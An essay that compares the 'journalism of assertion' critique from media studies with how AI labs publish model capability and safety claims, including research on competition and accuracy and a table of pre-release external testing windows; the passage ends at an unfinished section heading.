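# Kovach and Rosenstiel's "journalism of assertion" and how AI labs publish capability and safety claims

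## What Kovach and Rosenstiel meant by the journalism of assertion

The journalism of assertion is a term from media criticism for news reporting in which circulating a claim takes priority over establishing whether it is true. The American journalists Bill Kovach and Tom Rosenstiel introduced it in *Warp Speed* (1999), a book about the press and the impeachment of President Bill Clinton. They contrasted it with the journalism of verification, in which journalists establish what is true before publishing and value accuracy and context most. They argued that continuous news and competition for audiences were moving the press from verification towards assertion.

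Kovach and Rosenstiel wrote about newspapers and television. But the companies that train the most capable AI models, called labs or frontier developers, also make public claims that outsiders struggle to check. These include capability claims, about what a model can do, and safety claims, that a model's risks are low enough or its safeguards strong enough. Labs compete with one another, and they write most of the documents the public first uses to judge their models. The resemblance to the news business of the 1990s is easy to see but may be superficial. Testing whether the critique applies to labs requires knowing what it claims and how well it holds for news.

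### The argument of *Warp Speed*

In 1998 Kovach and Rosenstiel led the Committee of Concerned Journalists, a group of news professionals and educators worried about where journalism was heading. They used the coverage of Clinton's affair with Monica Lewinsky, a former White House intern, as a test case. In the first chapter of *Warp Speed*, they describe the scandal as the first major political event for a press in which tabloids, entertainment, argument and mainstream reporting had merged. Matt Drudge, who published gossip on the internet, for example, appeared with the columnist William Safire on NBC's *Meet the Press*.

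The chapter contrasts this with 1964, when FBI director J. Edgar Hoover invited reporters to listen to secret tapes showing that Martin Luther King Jr. was unfaithful to his wife. Nobody wrote the story. Kovach and Rosenstiel ask what CNN would do with such tapes if it knew that its rival MSNBC was about to receive them too. An editor who expects a rival to publish gains little by holding back, however weak the evidence is.

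Kovach and Rosenstiel attribute five features to what they call the "mixed media culture", one of which is the never-ending news cycle. An outlet airs an accusation immediately, speculates until the accused responds, and pieces the story together in public as the day goes on. Journalists have less time to decide beforehand what matters, so their account is less complete despite the extra hours of news.

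Sources also gain power over reporters because many outlets compete for a limited number of them. A source can take a story from one outlet to another and bargain over timing, anonymity and terms of use.

The growing number of outlets also removes gatekeepers, because a claim that one editor refuses can go to another. Kovach and Rosenstiel grant that the wider press is "richer, more democratic, more innovative", but they worry about the range of standards inside it. They borrow Gresham's law, the economic rule that bad money drives out good, and write that "the lowest standards tend to drive out the higher". This happens because, once a rival has published an unproven charge, an outlet that demands proof must either ignore what its audience is already discussing or pass on something it has not checked.

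The last two features have more to do with money. Argument overwhelms reporting because commentary costs far less than a team of reporters, producers and fact checkers, and new channels have hours to fill. A "blockbuster mentality" develops because the audience is fragmented, so the rare story that everyone will watch is very valuable. Such stories usually involve celebrity, scandal and downfall, and covering them costs less than covering the world.

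The critique gives at least two explanations for bad news coverage, haste and low cost. Even a channel that spent a week on a programme could fill it with unsupported opinion because opinion is cheap to produce.

Kovach and Rosenstiel want each news organisation to set its standards in advance, tell the public what they are, and keep to them even when rivals do not. These standards would cover, for example, when to use anonymous sources and whether to repeat an unsubstantiated charge because others have published it. They do not propose to rebuild the old gatekeeping press. They expect organisations that keep to their standards to benefit commercially, because scoops stay exclusive for only seconds and outlets will have to build their reputations on reliability, as newspapers did in a similar period of competition a century earlier.

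The chapter leaves mostly unresolved a tension between Gresham's law, which predicts that low standards win, and the proposed remedy, which depends on high standards attracting customers. In economics, the law applies when people must accept good and bad coins at the same face value, and fails if they can tell the coins apart and refuse the bad ones. The press version likewise depends on whether readers can see which outlets check their claims and whether they care. Kovach and Rosenstiel concede that readers must care, writing that verification and proportion will survive only if they matter to the public. Labs have something like these advance commitments in their published safety rules.

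### Four models in *Blur*

In 1999, Kovach and Rosenstiel used "assertion" to cover haste, punditry and partisan combat. *The State of the News Media 2005*, a report by Rosenstiel's research institute, the Project for Excellence in Journalism, used the term only for information that outlets offer with little time or attempt to check it independently, and gave partisan news a separate name. Its example of assertion was the coverage of allegations against John Kerry, the 2004 Democratic presidential candidate, by a group called Swift Boat Veterans for Truth. Talk shows and cable channels carried the allegations, and reporters needed weeks to find that they were unsubstantiated.

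*Blur*, which Kovach and Rosenstiel published in 2010 for general readers as well as journalists, distinguishes four models of journalism. iMediaEthics' *Journalist Bill Kovach About New Book 'Blur'* reproduces the definitions. Journalism of verification puts accuracy and context first. Journalism of assertion puts immediacy and volume first, and so "tends to become a passive conduit of information". Journalism of affirmation builds loyalty by confirming what its audience already believes, and selects facts for that purpose. Interest-group journalism consists of websites or single pieces of work, often investigative, that are usually funded by special interests and "designed to look like news".

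Kovach was noticeably milder about assertion under the narrower definition. When iMediaEthics asked whether any model was better than the others, Kovach called assertion "fine because it has journalism of verification embedded in it". Kovach gave the example of cable television, which is reporting but announces a fact before the truth is known, and said "it's all about speed". Kovach still called verification the key to the survival of democracy. But calling assertion "fine" is hard to reconcile with the 1999 chapter, which ended with the question of whether assertion would overwhelm verification. One way to reconcile them is to read "embedded" literally, so that a live report is tolerable when checking is under way and will reach the same audience soon. Some of the evidence below bears on whether that happens.

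A lab's own publications fit the assertion model poorly in one respect. A cable channel that relays an accusation is passing on someone else's claim, often without the means to check it, whereas a lab that announces a new model is making the claim itself. The lab ran the tests, holds the results and sells the product, which makes it look more like the interest-group model. Rosenstiel described the general development in NPR's *As Media Lines 'Blur,' We All Become Editors*, pointing out that the internet lets people who make the news, including corporations, "create their own journalism", so that the press becomes only one of several routes to the public. The Project for Excellence in Journalism had already warned in 2005 that corporations could deliver unchecked messages through their own news-like websites.

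The interest-group label does not fit exactly either, because its definition includes disguise and a lab puts its own name on its announcements. A lab's longer technical documents resemble scientific reports more than news, and some contain findings that embarrass the company.

The choice of model matters because the two predict different faults. If the cause is haste, some mistakes should flatter the lab and others should not, and extra time before publication should remove many of them. If the cause is self-interest, most errors and omissions should favour the lab, and a later deadline would do little about them. Both causes could operate at once, since a company in a hurry may drop the checks whose results it least wants to see.

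### What content studies of news found

Kovach and Rosenstiel based their book partly on three studies that their Committee carried out in 1998. The earliest is the Project for Excellence in Journalism's *The Clinton Crisis and the Press* (1998). Princeton Survey Research Associates, a polling firm, coded 1,565 statements and allegations from the first six days of the Lewinsky story. The sample covered network newscasts, morning shows, talk programmes, the front pages of five newspapers, and *Time* and *Newsweek*. Coders counted statements, not stories, so a report that Lewinsky alleged an affair and that Clinton denied it counted as two. They credited each statement with the best sourcing it received anywhere in the story, which favours the press. Pairs of coders worked independently on the same material to check that they agreed.

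Interpretation by journalists made up 41% of the statements. In 23% of all statements, the journalist offered analysis and cited some reporting for it, which let the audience judge its worth. The other 18% was unsupported opinion, speculation or judgement, which the researchers called punditry. The 41% figure is therefore not quite a measure of opinion, though people have often taken it as one. After adding claims that outlets repeated from other outlets without checking, the researchers concluded that 30% of what the press published rested on no sourcing by the outlet publishing it. Only 1% of statements had two or more named sources. The most frequent statement was that Clinton was in big trouble, and about a third of the time it was punditry.

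The basis for statements differed greatly between kinds of outlet, as the table shows. The figures are percentages from the Project for Excellence in Journalism, and rows may not add to 100 because of rounding.

| Kind of outlet | Named sources | Anonymous sources | Other media | Analysis | Punditry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | 36 | 38 | 12 | 12 | 3 |
| News magazines | 23 | 14 | 8 | 41 | 16 |
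| Evening news | 23 | 26 | 6 | 32 | 13 |
| Morning news | 20 | 19 | 21 | 22 | 18 |
| Sunday shows | 27 | 7 | 11 | 15 | 40 |
| Prime-time programmes | 21 | 10 | 12 | 42 | 16 |
| Nightly talk | 10 | 10 | 27 | 10 | 43 |
| *Nightline* (ABC) | 35 | 23 | 17 | 8 | 17 |

Newspapers printed almost no punditry, though they relied on anonymous sources more than other media. If the lowest standards were driving out higher ones, this had barely affected front pages by January 1998.

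The follow-up, the Project for Excellence in Journalism's *The Clinton Crisis and the Press: A Second Look*, examined 2,051 statements from days in January and March and recorded how outlets described their unnamed sources. In 59% of anonymously sourced statements, the description was as vague as "sources said" or "sources familiar with" the matter. Only 17% gave any hint of whose side the source was on, though the figure for tabloids was 30%. These figures illustrate the power of sources, who could stay anonymous even though this left the audience unable to allow for their bias.

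By October the Committee of Concerned Journalists could check the coverage against the report of Kenneth Starr, the independent counsel who investigated Clinton. Its study, *The Clinton/Lewinsky Story* (1998), followed six threads of the story from their first appearance. Much of the original reporting came from legitimate sources and held up, including the *New York Times* account of what Clinton's secretary, Betty Currie, had told investigators. Many outlets had also suggested that the president's agents wrote a memo of "talking points" for a witness, which would have been strong evidence of obstruction, but nobody could prove it. Starr's evidence did not support reports of eyewitnesses to the affair or rumours of a second intern.

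ABC reported, on the word of one anonymous source, that Lewinsky had kept a stained blue dress carrying physical evidence of the affair. Other outlets repeated the claim. The *Los Angeles Times* left it out because its reporters had not heard the tape it was based on. The Committee's February study listed the story as unproven, and by October the evidence showed that ABC had been right. The newspaper's decision was still reasonable, because it could not have known whether the claim was true when it decided, and the same standard would have kept out the false eyewitness stories. The charge of assertion is about what a publisher did to check a claim, so it can still hold when the claim is later confirmed.

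The 1998 studies are limited evidence for the larger thesis. The Committee was testing its own leaders' worry. It had no matching sample from an earlier scandal such as Watergate, so its figures cannot show a decline. The sample's round-the-clock coverage came from a few CNN programmes, so it provides little evidence about the effect of continuous news.

Justin Lewis and Stephen Cushion, media researchers at Cardiff University, tested that effect more directly in *The Thirst to Be First* (2009). They analysed 164 hours of two British 24-hour channels, BBC News 24 and Sky News, from 2004 to 2007, and compared items the channels labelled "breaking news" with the rest. Over that period, breaking news grew from 2.4% to 11% of news time on the BBC channel and from 7.3% to 13% on Sky. By most of their measures, it was less thoroughly reported than conventional news. A reporter on location featured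 in 16% of breaking items, compared with 36% of the others. There were 20 on-screen sources per 100 breaking items, compared with 71 per 100 news items overall.

The race was nearly pointless. In a separate sample of 63 stories that both channels treated as breaking, the gap between them was three minutes or less in 43 cases. By 2007 more than half of breaking items were also predictable events, such as scheduled announcements and court verdicts. In January 2006, for example, both channels reported as breaking news that the Bank of England had left interest rates unchanged, as nearly everybody expected.

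Lewis and Cushion did not check whether breaking items were false more often, and the number of visible sources is only a rough measure of quality, since one good source can outweigh four poor ones. Even so, they compared items of differing urgency on the same channel, which makes their study better evidence about speed than anything in the 1998 studies.

*The Changing TV News Landscape* (Pew Research Center, 2013) reported that commentary and opinion filled 63% of airtime on CNN, Fox News and MSNBC in late 2012, which suggests that argument outweighed reporting on American cable news. Pew based the figure on 108 hours of programming from three days. According to the International Business Times, Pew classed a whole story as opinion once a quarter of it was opinionated, so the actual proportion of opinion could be lower. The share also varied by channel, from 46% on CNN to 85% on MSNBC.

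Between 2007 and 2012, live events and live reports fell from 33% to 23% of daytime cable news, while interviews rose from 39% to 51%. Pew's researchers noted that interviews need no crew or correspondent on the scene and cost far less. Cost seems to have driven the change, which fits the part of *Warp Speed* about cheap argument but doesn't support the part about haste.

Evidence for Gresham's law is mixed too. Cushion, Lewis and Roger (2015), in *Adopting or resisting 24-hour news logic on evening bulletins*, followed British evening bulletins from 1991 to 2012 and found that they moved towards live, less scripted reporting, which fits the law if live formats have lower standards. American network newscasts hardly changed, despite decades of competition from cable. The Pew Research Center found that their average edited story lasted 141 seconds in 2007 and 142 in 2012. Editing matters because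 it lets producers check words against pictures before broadcast. Edited stories took up 84% of network evening news and 11% of cable news, according to the Pew Research Center (2004).

Together, the studies support a modest version of the critique. Urgent news carries less visible evidence than other news, and unsupported opinion was common on talk programmes and cable. A general decline of the press into assertion remains unproven, and some large outlets did not follow this pattern.

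### Objections

Critics suspect this kind of argument of nostalgia. RealClearHistory's *The Myth of Media's 'Golden Age'* (2014), a response to a later book about angry commentary on radio and cable, objects that such histories turn once-prominent journalists into heroes and repeat myths about what the press achieved. *Warp Speed* is open to the same complaint. It opens with a story about the restraint of reporters in 1964, who kept quiet about King's private life but also about an FBI director's campaign to destroy him. Evidence of that campaign took nearly two decades to come out.

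In their 1999 chapter, Kovach and Rosenstiel reject any attempt to restore what they call a "lost homogeneity". Rosenstiel said in a *Columbia Journalism Review* Q&A (2010) that the conventional press had always been "too reliant on authority" and too ready to be a conduit for officials. Investigative reporters later challenged that habit, but fast-moving cable news gave power back to officials by leaving reporters less time to probe. This position defends verification as a standard without praising the past, but the historical measurements are still missing, so the claim of decline remains weak. The comparison with AI labs doesn't depend on that claim, because it doesn't require labs to have published more carefully in the past.

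A more interesting objection is that live news corrects itself. The journalism professor Jeff Jarvis made this case for online reporting, arguing in a passage reprinted in Mumbrella's *Perfection or beta?* that "the reporting, the knowledge are never done and never perfect", and that openness about gaps can do what printed newspapers relied on corrections to do. Wasserman (2009), in *Keeping online news honest*, reports the moral argument that a site that labels its work unfinished is more honest than a newspaper clinging to a "myth of perfection".

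Some of the evidence supports Jarvis. Bloggers helped to expose errors at CBS in 2004. The Project for Excellence in Journalism found that analysis and punditry fell from 37% of statements in the Lewinsky coverage in January to 26% in March. Its researchers took this as a sign that the press had reacted to criticism. But the March sample covered three days dominated by one leaked document, and the comparison left out the Sunday talk shows and *Larry King Live*. Punditry made up 69% of King's programme on those three days.

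However, when the channels in Lewis and Cushion's 2004 sample returned to a breaking story, 11% of the follow-ups concentrated on new information and 38% repeated or clarified what viewers already knew. In July 2004 the British channels reported an attempted break-in to the cockpit of a United Airlines flight out of Sydney, and Sky's presenter brought up a militant group's threat to turn Australia into "pools of blood". Within about an hour it emerged that there had been no break-in attempt and that the pilot had turned back because of a hoax note in a toilet. Viewers who switched off after ten minutes missed the correction.

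Newspapers rarely correct their errors either. According to *Let's Talk* in Nieman Reports, they correct about 2% of factual errors, and only 3% when the sources in the stories had reported the mistakes. Correction after publication therefore needs someone with a reason to make it and a way to reach the people who saw the error. Jarvis's best point, about stating what one does not know at the time of publication, still holds. Such a caveat takes little effort and reaches everyone who reads the claim.

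Kovach and Rosenstiel agree with the objection that the new media gave far more people access to information and to an audience. Rosenstiel told the Columbia Journalism Review that an open system, with audiences able to push back, could produce far better journalism than the old one. But he added that nobody can assume the crowd pushing back is informed, and he singled out statistical claims, which a credulous reader may accept because they sound like research.

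This exchange depends on whether readers have access to the underlying facts. A blogger in 2004 could examine a document that CBS had put on the air, but no number of readers can examine a conversation that only an anonymous source heard. Readers can check some claims about AI models, because anyone with access to a released model can try it on a task. But labs run many tests for dangerous abilities internally, on versions of the model that the public never uses.

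### What a lab publishes, and three tests of it

A lab usually announces a model with a launch post, which is a blog post or press release that describes what is new and why customers should want it. The post often includes a table of scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to compare models. The table typically sets the new model beside its predecessor and its rivals. Most capability claims reach the public in this form.

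Safety claims mostly appear in the system card, also called a model card, which reports the tests the lab ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. The card may refer to the lab's safety framework, its published rules for which safeguards a test result requires and which results stop a release. The framework exists before the model does, and the lab applies it to that model in the card.

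Sometimes an external evaluator, an organisation outside the lab, tests the model or reviews the lab's evidence. The evaluator may publish its own report, or the lab may summarise the work in its system card. The testing window is the time the evaluator has with the model before release.

These documents have different authors and purposes, so a fault in one may not appear in another. A launch post is partly advertising, and few readers expect a balanced account of the evidence. A system card warrants a stricter reading because people may rely on it to decide whether a model is safe to use.

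Three tests apply to all of them: verification, proportion and depth. Kovach and Rosenstiel count the first two among the traditional values of news, though the definitions here are narrower than theirs. Depth draws on a related idea in the Project for Excellence in Journalism's 2005 report, that "Trust Me" journalism must give way to "Show Me" journalism.

**Verification** is a check made before publication by someone who could find the claim false. That person needs access to the evidence, the skill to interpret it, and the freedom to report an unwelcome answer. They may work for the publisher, as a newspaper's editor does. Rereading a press release for style errors is not verification, and neither is a test that the claim could not have failed.

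**Proportion** means giving each finding the prominence that its importance and evidence deserve. The *New York Times* reported Betty Currie's account accurately in 1998 but placed her lawyer's response in the seventeenth paragraph, as the Committee of Concerned Journalists noted. A document's arrangement can mislead even when every sentence is correct. For a lab, proportion depends on which findings appear in the launch post and which appear only deep in the system card.

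**Depth** means giving readers enough evidence and reasoning to judge a conclusion for themselves. The 1998 coders applied this standard when they separated analysis, which had some reporting behind it, from punditry, which had none. A long system card can still lack depth if it describes dozens of tests but doesn't explain how their results support the conclusion that the model is safe to release.

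## Why a race to publish can shorten checking

For the CNN editor in Kovach and Rosenstiel's example, each extra hour of checking lowers the risk of broadcasting something false but raises the risk that MSNBC broadcasts first. Kovach and Rosenstiel assume that this pressure shortens checking. It often does, but how much depends on what the publisher would gain from being first and lose from an error. Under some conditions, having a rival makes a publisher more careful.

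### A model of the trade-off

A small model, made for this comparison with invented numbers, illustrates the trade-off precisely. Kovach and Rosenstiel use nothing like it.

Suppose a publisher checks a claim for t days and then publishes it. Before any checking, the chance that the claim is wrong is p. Checking removes errors at a steady rate λ, so after t days the chance of error has fallen to p·e^(−λt). A rival publishes first at a rate of h per day, which leaves the publisher with a chance of e^(−ht) of still being first. Being first is worth V. Publishing a wrong claim costs L on average, counting the chance that nobody catches the error. The publisher then wants to choose t to maximise

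V·e^(−ht) − L·p·e^(−λt)

The best time to publish comes when a little more checking would lose as much, through the risk of coming second, as it would save in avoided errors. If λ is greater than h, that time is

t* = ln(λpL / (hV)) / (λ − h)

When this number is negative, even the first hour of checking leaves the publisher worse off, so publishing at once is best. If h is greater than λ, rivals arrive faster than checking removes errors, and the only sensible choices are to publish at once or never.

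The table uses p = 0.4 and λ = 0.2 a day, which means that checking halves the chance of error every three and a half days. It gives the best checking time and the chance that a claim published after that much checking is wrong.

| Average cost of an error | Rival takes 20 days on average (h = 0.05) | Rival takes 10 days on average (h = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| L = 0.5V | None; 40% | None; 40% |
| L = V | 3.1 days; 21% | None; 40% |
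| L = 2V | 7.8 days; 8% | 4.7 days; 16% |
| L = 5V | 13.9 days; 2.5% | 13.9 days; 2.5% |

When the loss from an error is twice the gain from being first, doubling the rivalry shortens checking by three days and nearly doubles the chance of error. When the loss only equals the gain, the same change ends checking altogether. When the loss is five times the gain, the change makes no difference. More rivalry shortens checking only while t* is below 1/h, the rival's average time to publish. A publisher that needs longer than that will probably come second anyway, so it has little to lose by continuing to check.

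L depends as much on how likely readers are to find an error as on how much the publisher loses when they do. Suppose the publisher would lose 10V. If readers find one error in five, L is 2V, and a publisher whose rival takes ten days on average should check for 4.7 days. If they find one in twenty, L is 0.5V and the publisher should publish at once. Rivalry therefore has less effect on checking where readers are likely to catch errors and the publisher loses a lot when they do. How much a lab loses depends on who reads its claims and what they can do about a false one.

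The model counts only the time that checking takes, so it leaves out the part of the critique about cheap opinion. It also treats all errors alike, which is unrealistic for a company describing its own product. Understating the product loses sales immediately, while overstating it does the company no harm until somebody notices. A company in a race would therefore have less reason to check flattering claims than unflattering ones. Because haste can produce errors that favour a lab, such errors are weaker evidence of deliberate self-interest than they first appear.

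### Races between scientists

This is hard to test on news because nobody scores thousands of stories for accuracy. Such scores do exist for structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that rates every structure on standard measures of quality. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used the archive to test whether competition to publish first makes the work worse.

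Being first is valuable in this field, but the winner doesn't take everything. Hill and Stein found in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025) that teams that lose a race receive 21% fewer citations and are less likely to publish in top journals.

*Race to the Bottom* covers 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind in the archive. Hill and Stein combined three measures of quality: how sharp the experimental data were, how well the proposed structure fitted data not used to build it, and how many of its bond angles were implausible. The archive calculates or validates these measures, so scientists cannot inflate them. Hill and Stein estimated how important a protein looked in advance by predicting its paper's citations from facts such as the species the protein came from and how many papers already discussed it.

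Hill and Stein found that proteins predicted to be important attracted more races. Teams working on proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted importance finished about two and a half months sooner than teams working on those at the 10th, and the quality of their work was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Greater difficulty appears to explain only part of the quality gap between more and less important proteins. Allowing for the size of the molecule, a good predictor of difficulty, reduced the gap by only a tenth. The same lead researchers also did worse work on their more important projects. The most convincing check used structural-genomics groups, publicly funded consortia that try to cover as many kinds of protein as possible and publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures. These groups have less reason to race but face the same difficulty with a given protein. Their quality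 also fell as importance rose, but much less steeply. Hill and Stein attribute the difference to competition, which they estimate lowers quality by 0.4 standard deviations and shortens the work by just over four months, or about 20%. They consider the quality estimate conservative because the consortia may also compete a little.

The consortia also finished more than a year sooner than other teams on average, partly because they seldom wrote a paper, and their work was no worse. So when organisations spend their time on different things, total time is a poor measure of how carefully they worked. The same caution applies when comparing two labs' testing windows.

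Hill and Stein also ran an experiment on 309 structural biologists. They asked each to imagine a project, and randomly told some that a rival was probably working on something very similar and others that this was unlikely. Those told a rival was likely expected to submit a paper in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. Their score for planned checks, such as repeating key experiments and reviewing code, was only 3.4% lower, though the drop was between 5% and 10% for repeating the main experiment and running additional ones. These answers are stated intentions, and only about a tenth of the invited scientists replied. But if the answers are accurate, hurried scientists mostly keep the same list of checks and spend less time on the work. An AI lab's list of completed tests could likewise look much the same after a rushed release as after a slow one.

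The pattern probably extends beyond proteins. In a survey of more than 8,000 researchers, those in every field expected to take less time when a rival was likely, and those in most fields planned fewer checks.

The archive can also be used to test Jarvis's argument about online news, that publication begins a process of correction. Other teams later produced better versions of many rushed structures, which closed about three-quarters of the quality gap. The first improvement took 3.1 years on average. It usually required a new experiment, and Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. In the meantime, about 35% of the structures from ordinary teams were not sharp enough for designing drugs. Correction did work here, but public data, an agreed measure of quality and scientists with a reason to redo the work all helped.

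One remedy is to reduce the penalty for finishing second, which lowers V. Some journals now promise to treat a paper as new even if a rival narrowly beat it to publication. Structural biologists once had a stronger custom of leaving a protein alone after another team announced that it had grown crystals of it. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved structures became scarcer, which is a discouraging precedent for voluntary restraint among competitors.

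### Copying in online news

Online news works on a much shorter timescale. Cagé, Hervé and Viaud (2017), in *The Production of Information in an Online World*, collected everything that 86 French news outlets published online in 2013, about 2.5 million documents. They used software to group articles about the same event, identifying about 25,000 events, and to find passages that one outlet had copied word for word from another.

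On average, a story reached the readers of other outlets 169 minutes after it first appeared, but in a quarter of cases it took less than four minutes. Only about a third of the text was original. Leaving aside text from news agencies, only 3.4% of documents named the competitor they had copied.

An outlet can hardly telephone a source in four minutes, let alone establish whether a story is true. However, much of the copied text came from news agencies, which outlets pay and have some reason to trust, and outlets reacted fastest to agency reports. Cagé and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so we cannot tell from their figures whether fast copies were more often wrong. The lack of credit is still a problem, because a reader who finds the same fact on five sites may think it has been confirmed five times when only one reporter, or none, has checked it.

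Cagé and colleagues found that readers partly preserve the value of a scoop when other outlets copy it quickly. They estimated that original material made up about a third of online content but between 45% and 61% of what people read. Among articles on the same event, one whose share of original text was 50 percentage points higher received about 40% more shares on Facebook. This gives outlets a reason to investigate, but also a reason to rush, since readers may also reward a false exclusive for being original.

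### When a rival makes publishers more careful

Readers might reward checking if they could tell which outlets had done it. *The newsroom dilemma* (Pant and Trombetta, 2025) presents a model in which competition helps them tell. Two outlets receive the same kind of early tip, which is probably but not certainly right. Each can publish at once, or pay to research the story and publish the truth later. Only some outlets are capable of this research, and readers cannot see which. An outlet gains from publishing first and from readers believing it is capable.

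An outlet without competitors gets little credit for research, because an outlet that publishes a tip without checking it will often be right too. With two outlets, readers can see who published second. In Pant and Trombetta's model, only an outlet that has done research ever publishes second, so a later story identifies a careful outlet. A rival therefore increases the reputational reward for checking but also adds the fear of losing the scoop. They show that the fear outweighs the reward only when the scoop is worth a lot. They expect competition to harm reporting on urgent events such as terrorist attacks and to improve slower investigations.

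The result depends on what readers can observe. A rival adds no information about quality and only shortens checking if readers cannot tell who published first. The same is true if they can see exactly when each outlet published, and so whether it did research. But outlets have the strongest incentive to check when readers can fully see their research, with or without a rival. Disclosing how much checking took place could therefore do more good than changing the number of competitors.

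The same model complicates Kovach and Rosenstiel's point about the power of sources. If the scoop is valuable, a source who wants a rumour published quickly should give it to both outlets, since each will fear that the other will publish first. If the scoop is worth little and the outlets have little other motive to check, the source should give it to only one, because two might compete to look careful.

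Other economists reach less hopeful conclusions. Pant and Trombetta describe a model by Shahanaghi (2023) in which competition increases misreporting, and readers' distrust of very quick stories only partly offsets the increase. In another model, by Andreottola and De Moragas (2025), adding a second outlet improves fact-checking, but adding more reduces it unless readers choose to wait. The evidence for the optimistic view is also limited. Pant and Trombetta cite Knobel (2018), who found that watchdog reporting took up a growing share of nine American newspapers between 1991 and 2011, but much else about newspapers changed in those years.

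Rivals can also improve accuracy more directly, by finding one another's mistakes. In the illustrative model above, this raises L. The publisher that faces a penalty of 10V and a 20% chance of getting caught checks for 7.8 days. If a new competitor doubles h to 0.1 but also raises the chance of getting caught to about 27%, checking still takes 7.8 days. If the chance rises to 50% instead, checking lengthens to 13.9 days.

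Pant and Trombetta suggest that technology companies face a similar dilemma, but reputation may do less to encourage checking at AI labs than at the newsrooms they study. Customers learn little from the order of release, because a later model may have had more testing or may just have taken longer to train. Rivals can also catch errors only in claims they can test, so competition is more likely to keep capability claims accurate than safety claims based on a lab's internal tests.

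## How much time safety tests get before a model is released

AI labs have nothing like the protein archive that Hill and Stein used, but some labs and external evaluators publish how much time they had for testing, which is a rough check on whether speed is displacing verification. Kovach and Rosenstiel never considered such a measure, but their argument, applied to labs, implies that testing time would shrink as competition grows, and that safety claims would be checked less as a result.

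### The *Financial Times* report

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it allowed for safety tests. According to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the newspaper cited eight people and reported that staff and outside groups had recently had "just days" to assess new models. Testers of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had up to six months. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* cites a person familiar with the GPT-4 tests, who said testers found dangerous capabilities after two months. A test lasting a few days could easily have missed them.

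The newspaper's sources blamed OpenAI's desire to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. OpenAI had also committed to special tests for misuse, such as help with biological weapons. In these tests, experts fine-tune a model, training it further on chosen material to bring out abilities that ordinary questions might miss. The newspaper reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models.

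OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are", in remarks that Outsource Accelerator reprinted.

The sources were anonymous, as many were in the Lewinsky coverage, but published testing windows provide a partial check on what they said.

### Documented testing windows

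*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, compiles much of the public record up to April 2026. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, did the research. The compiler spot-checked and corrected the results, and advises readers who need certainty to consult the originals. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), part of a review of labs' safety practices, gives the same access date for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a matching range for GPT-5. The figures for o1-preview, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are based on wording that miclchen quotes from system cards and evaluators' reports. The last row of the table comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

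The table lists five evaluators. METR, a nonprofit, measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own. Apollo Research looks for deception and sabotage by models, and SecureBio studies biological risks. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI) are government bodies.

| Model | Lab | Released | Evaluator | Testing window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
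| o1-preview | OpenAI | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | METR | About 1 week |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | OpenAI | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or 3 weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | September 2025 | UK AISI, Apollo | Less than a week |
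| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | OpenAI | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | November 2025 | US CAISI | 1 week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 2026 | US CAISI | 1 week |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September 2026 | Apollo | 3 days |

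The *Financial Times* was right that some testers had only days. METR had six days with o1-preview and seven with GPT-4.5, the last two OpenAI models in the table from before the article. But METR had about three weeks with o3, which OpenAI was preparing to release at the time. Other testers of o3 may have had much less, since a lab can give each group a different amount of time.

Reported testing times can be hard to compare. For o3, OpenAI wrote that the testing spanned 15 days, while METR wrote that it took "only three weeks". Both figures are correct if OpenAI counted working days.

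The time outside evaluators get to test a model before release has both risen and fallen. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from one week in February 2025 to three weeks in April, stayed at three weeks for GPT-5, and then fell to two. UK AISI had up to a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, eight days with Opus 4.5 and three working days with Opus 4.6. The most recent testing periods are among the shortest, but they involve different evaluators running different tests, and there are too few to establish a trend.

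The size of the drop from six months to a few days is also unclear. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before its release, but did not publish how long each had access. For GPT-4o, released in May 2024, outside testers worked on a series of unfinished versions from early March until late June, so some of their work came after the launch. Those long campaigns involved many people and several versions of a model, while METR's six days with o1-preview were one organisation's work on one model. Comparing them exaggerates the drop, though it is hard to believe that there was none.

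Many labs commission outside tests without publishing how long the tests lasted, so the test periods that are published may be longer or shorter than is typical. Labs have more reason to publicize a long test period than a short one, but evaluators often mention a short one to explain the limits of their findings.

The Future of Life Institute asked companies for the longest continuous access they had given any external evaluator before release. OpenAI reported two to three weeks for GPT-5, Google DeepMind three to five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI more than five weeks for Grok 4. Google DeepMind and xAI did not name their evaluators, so outsiders cannot check the figures with them. The institute found no mention of external pre-release testing for the Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba models it reviewed.

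### Twenty business days

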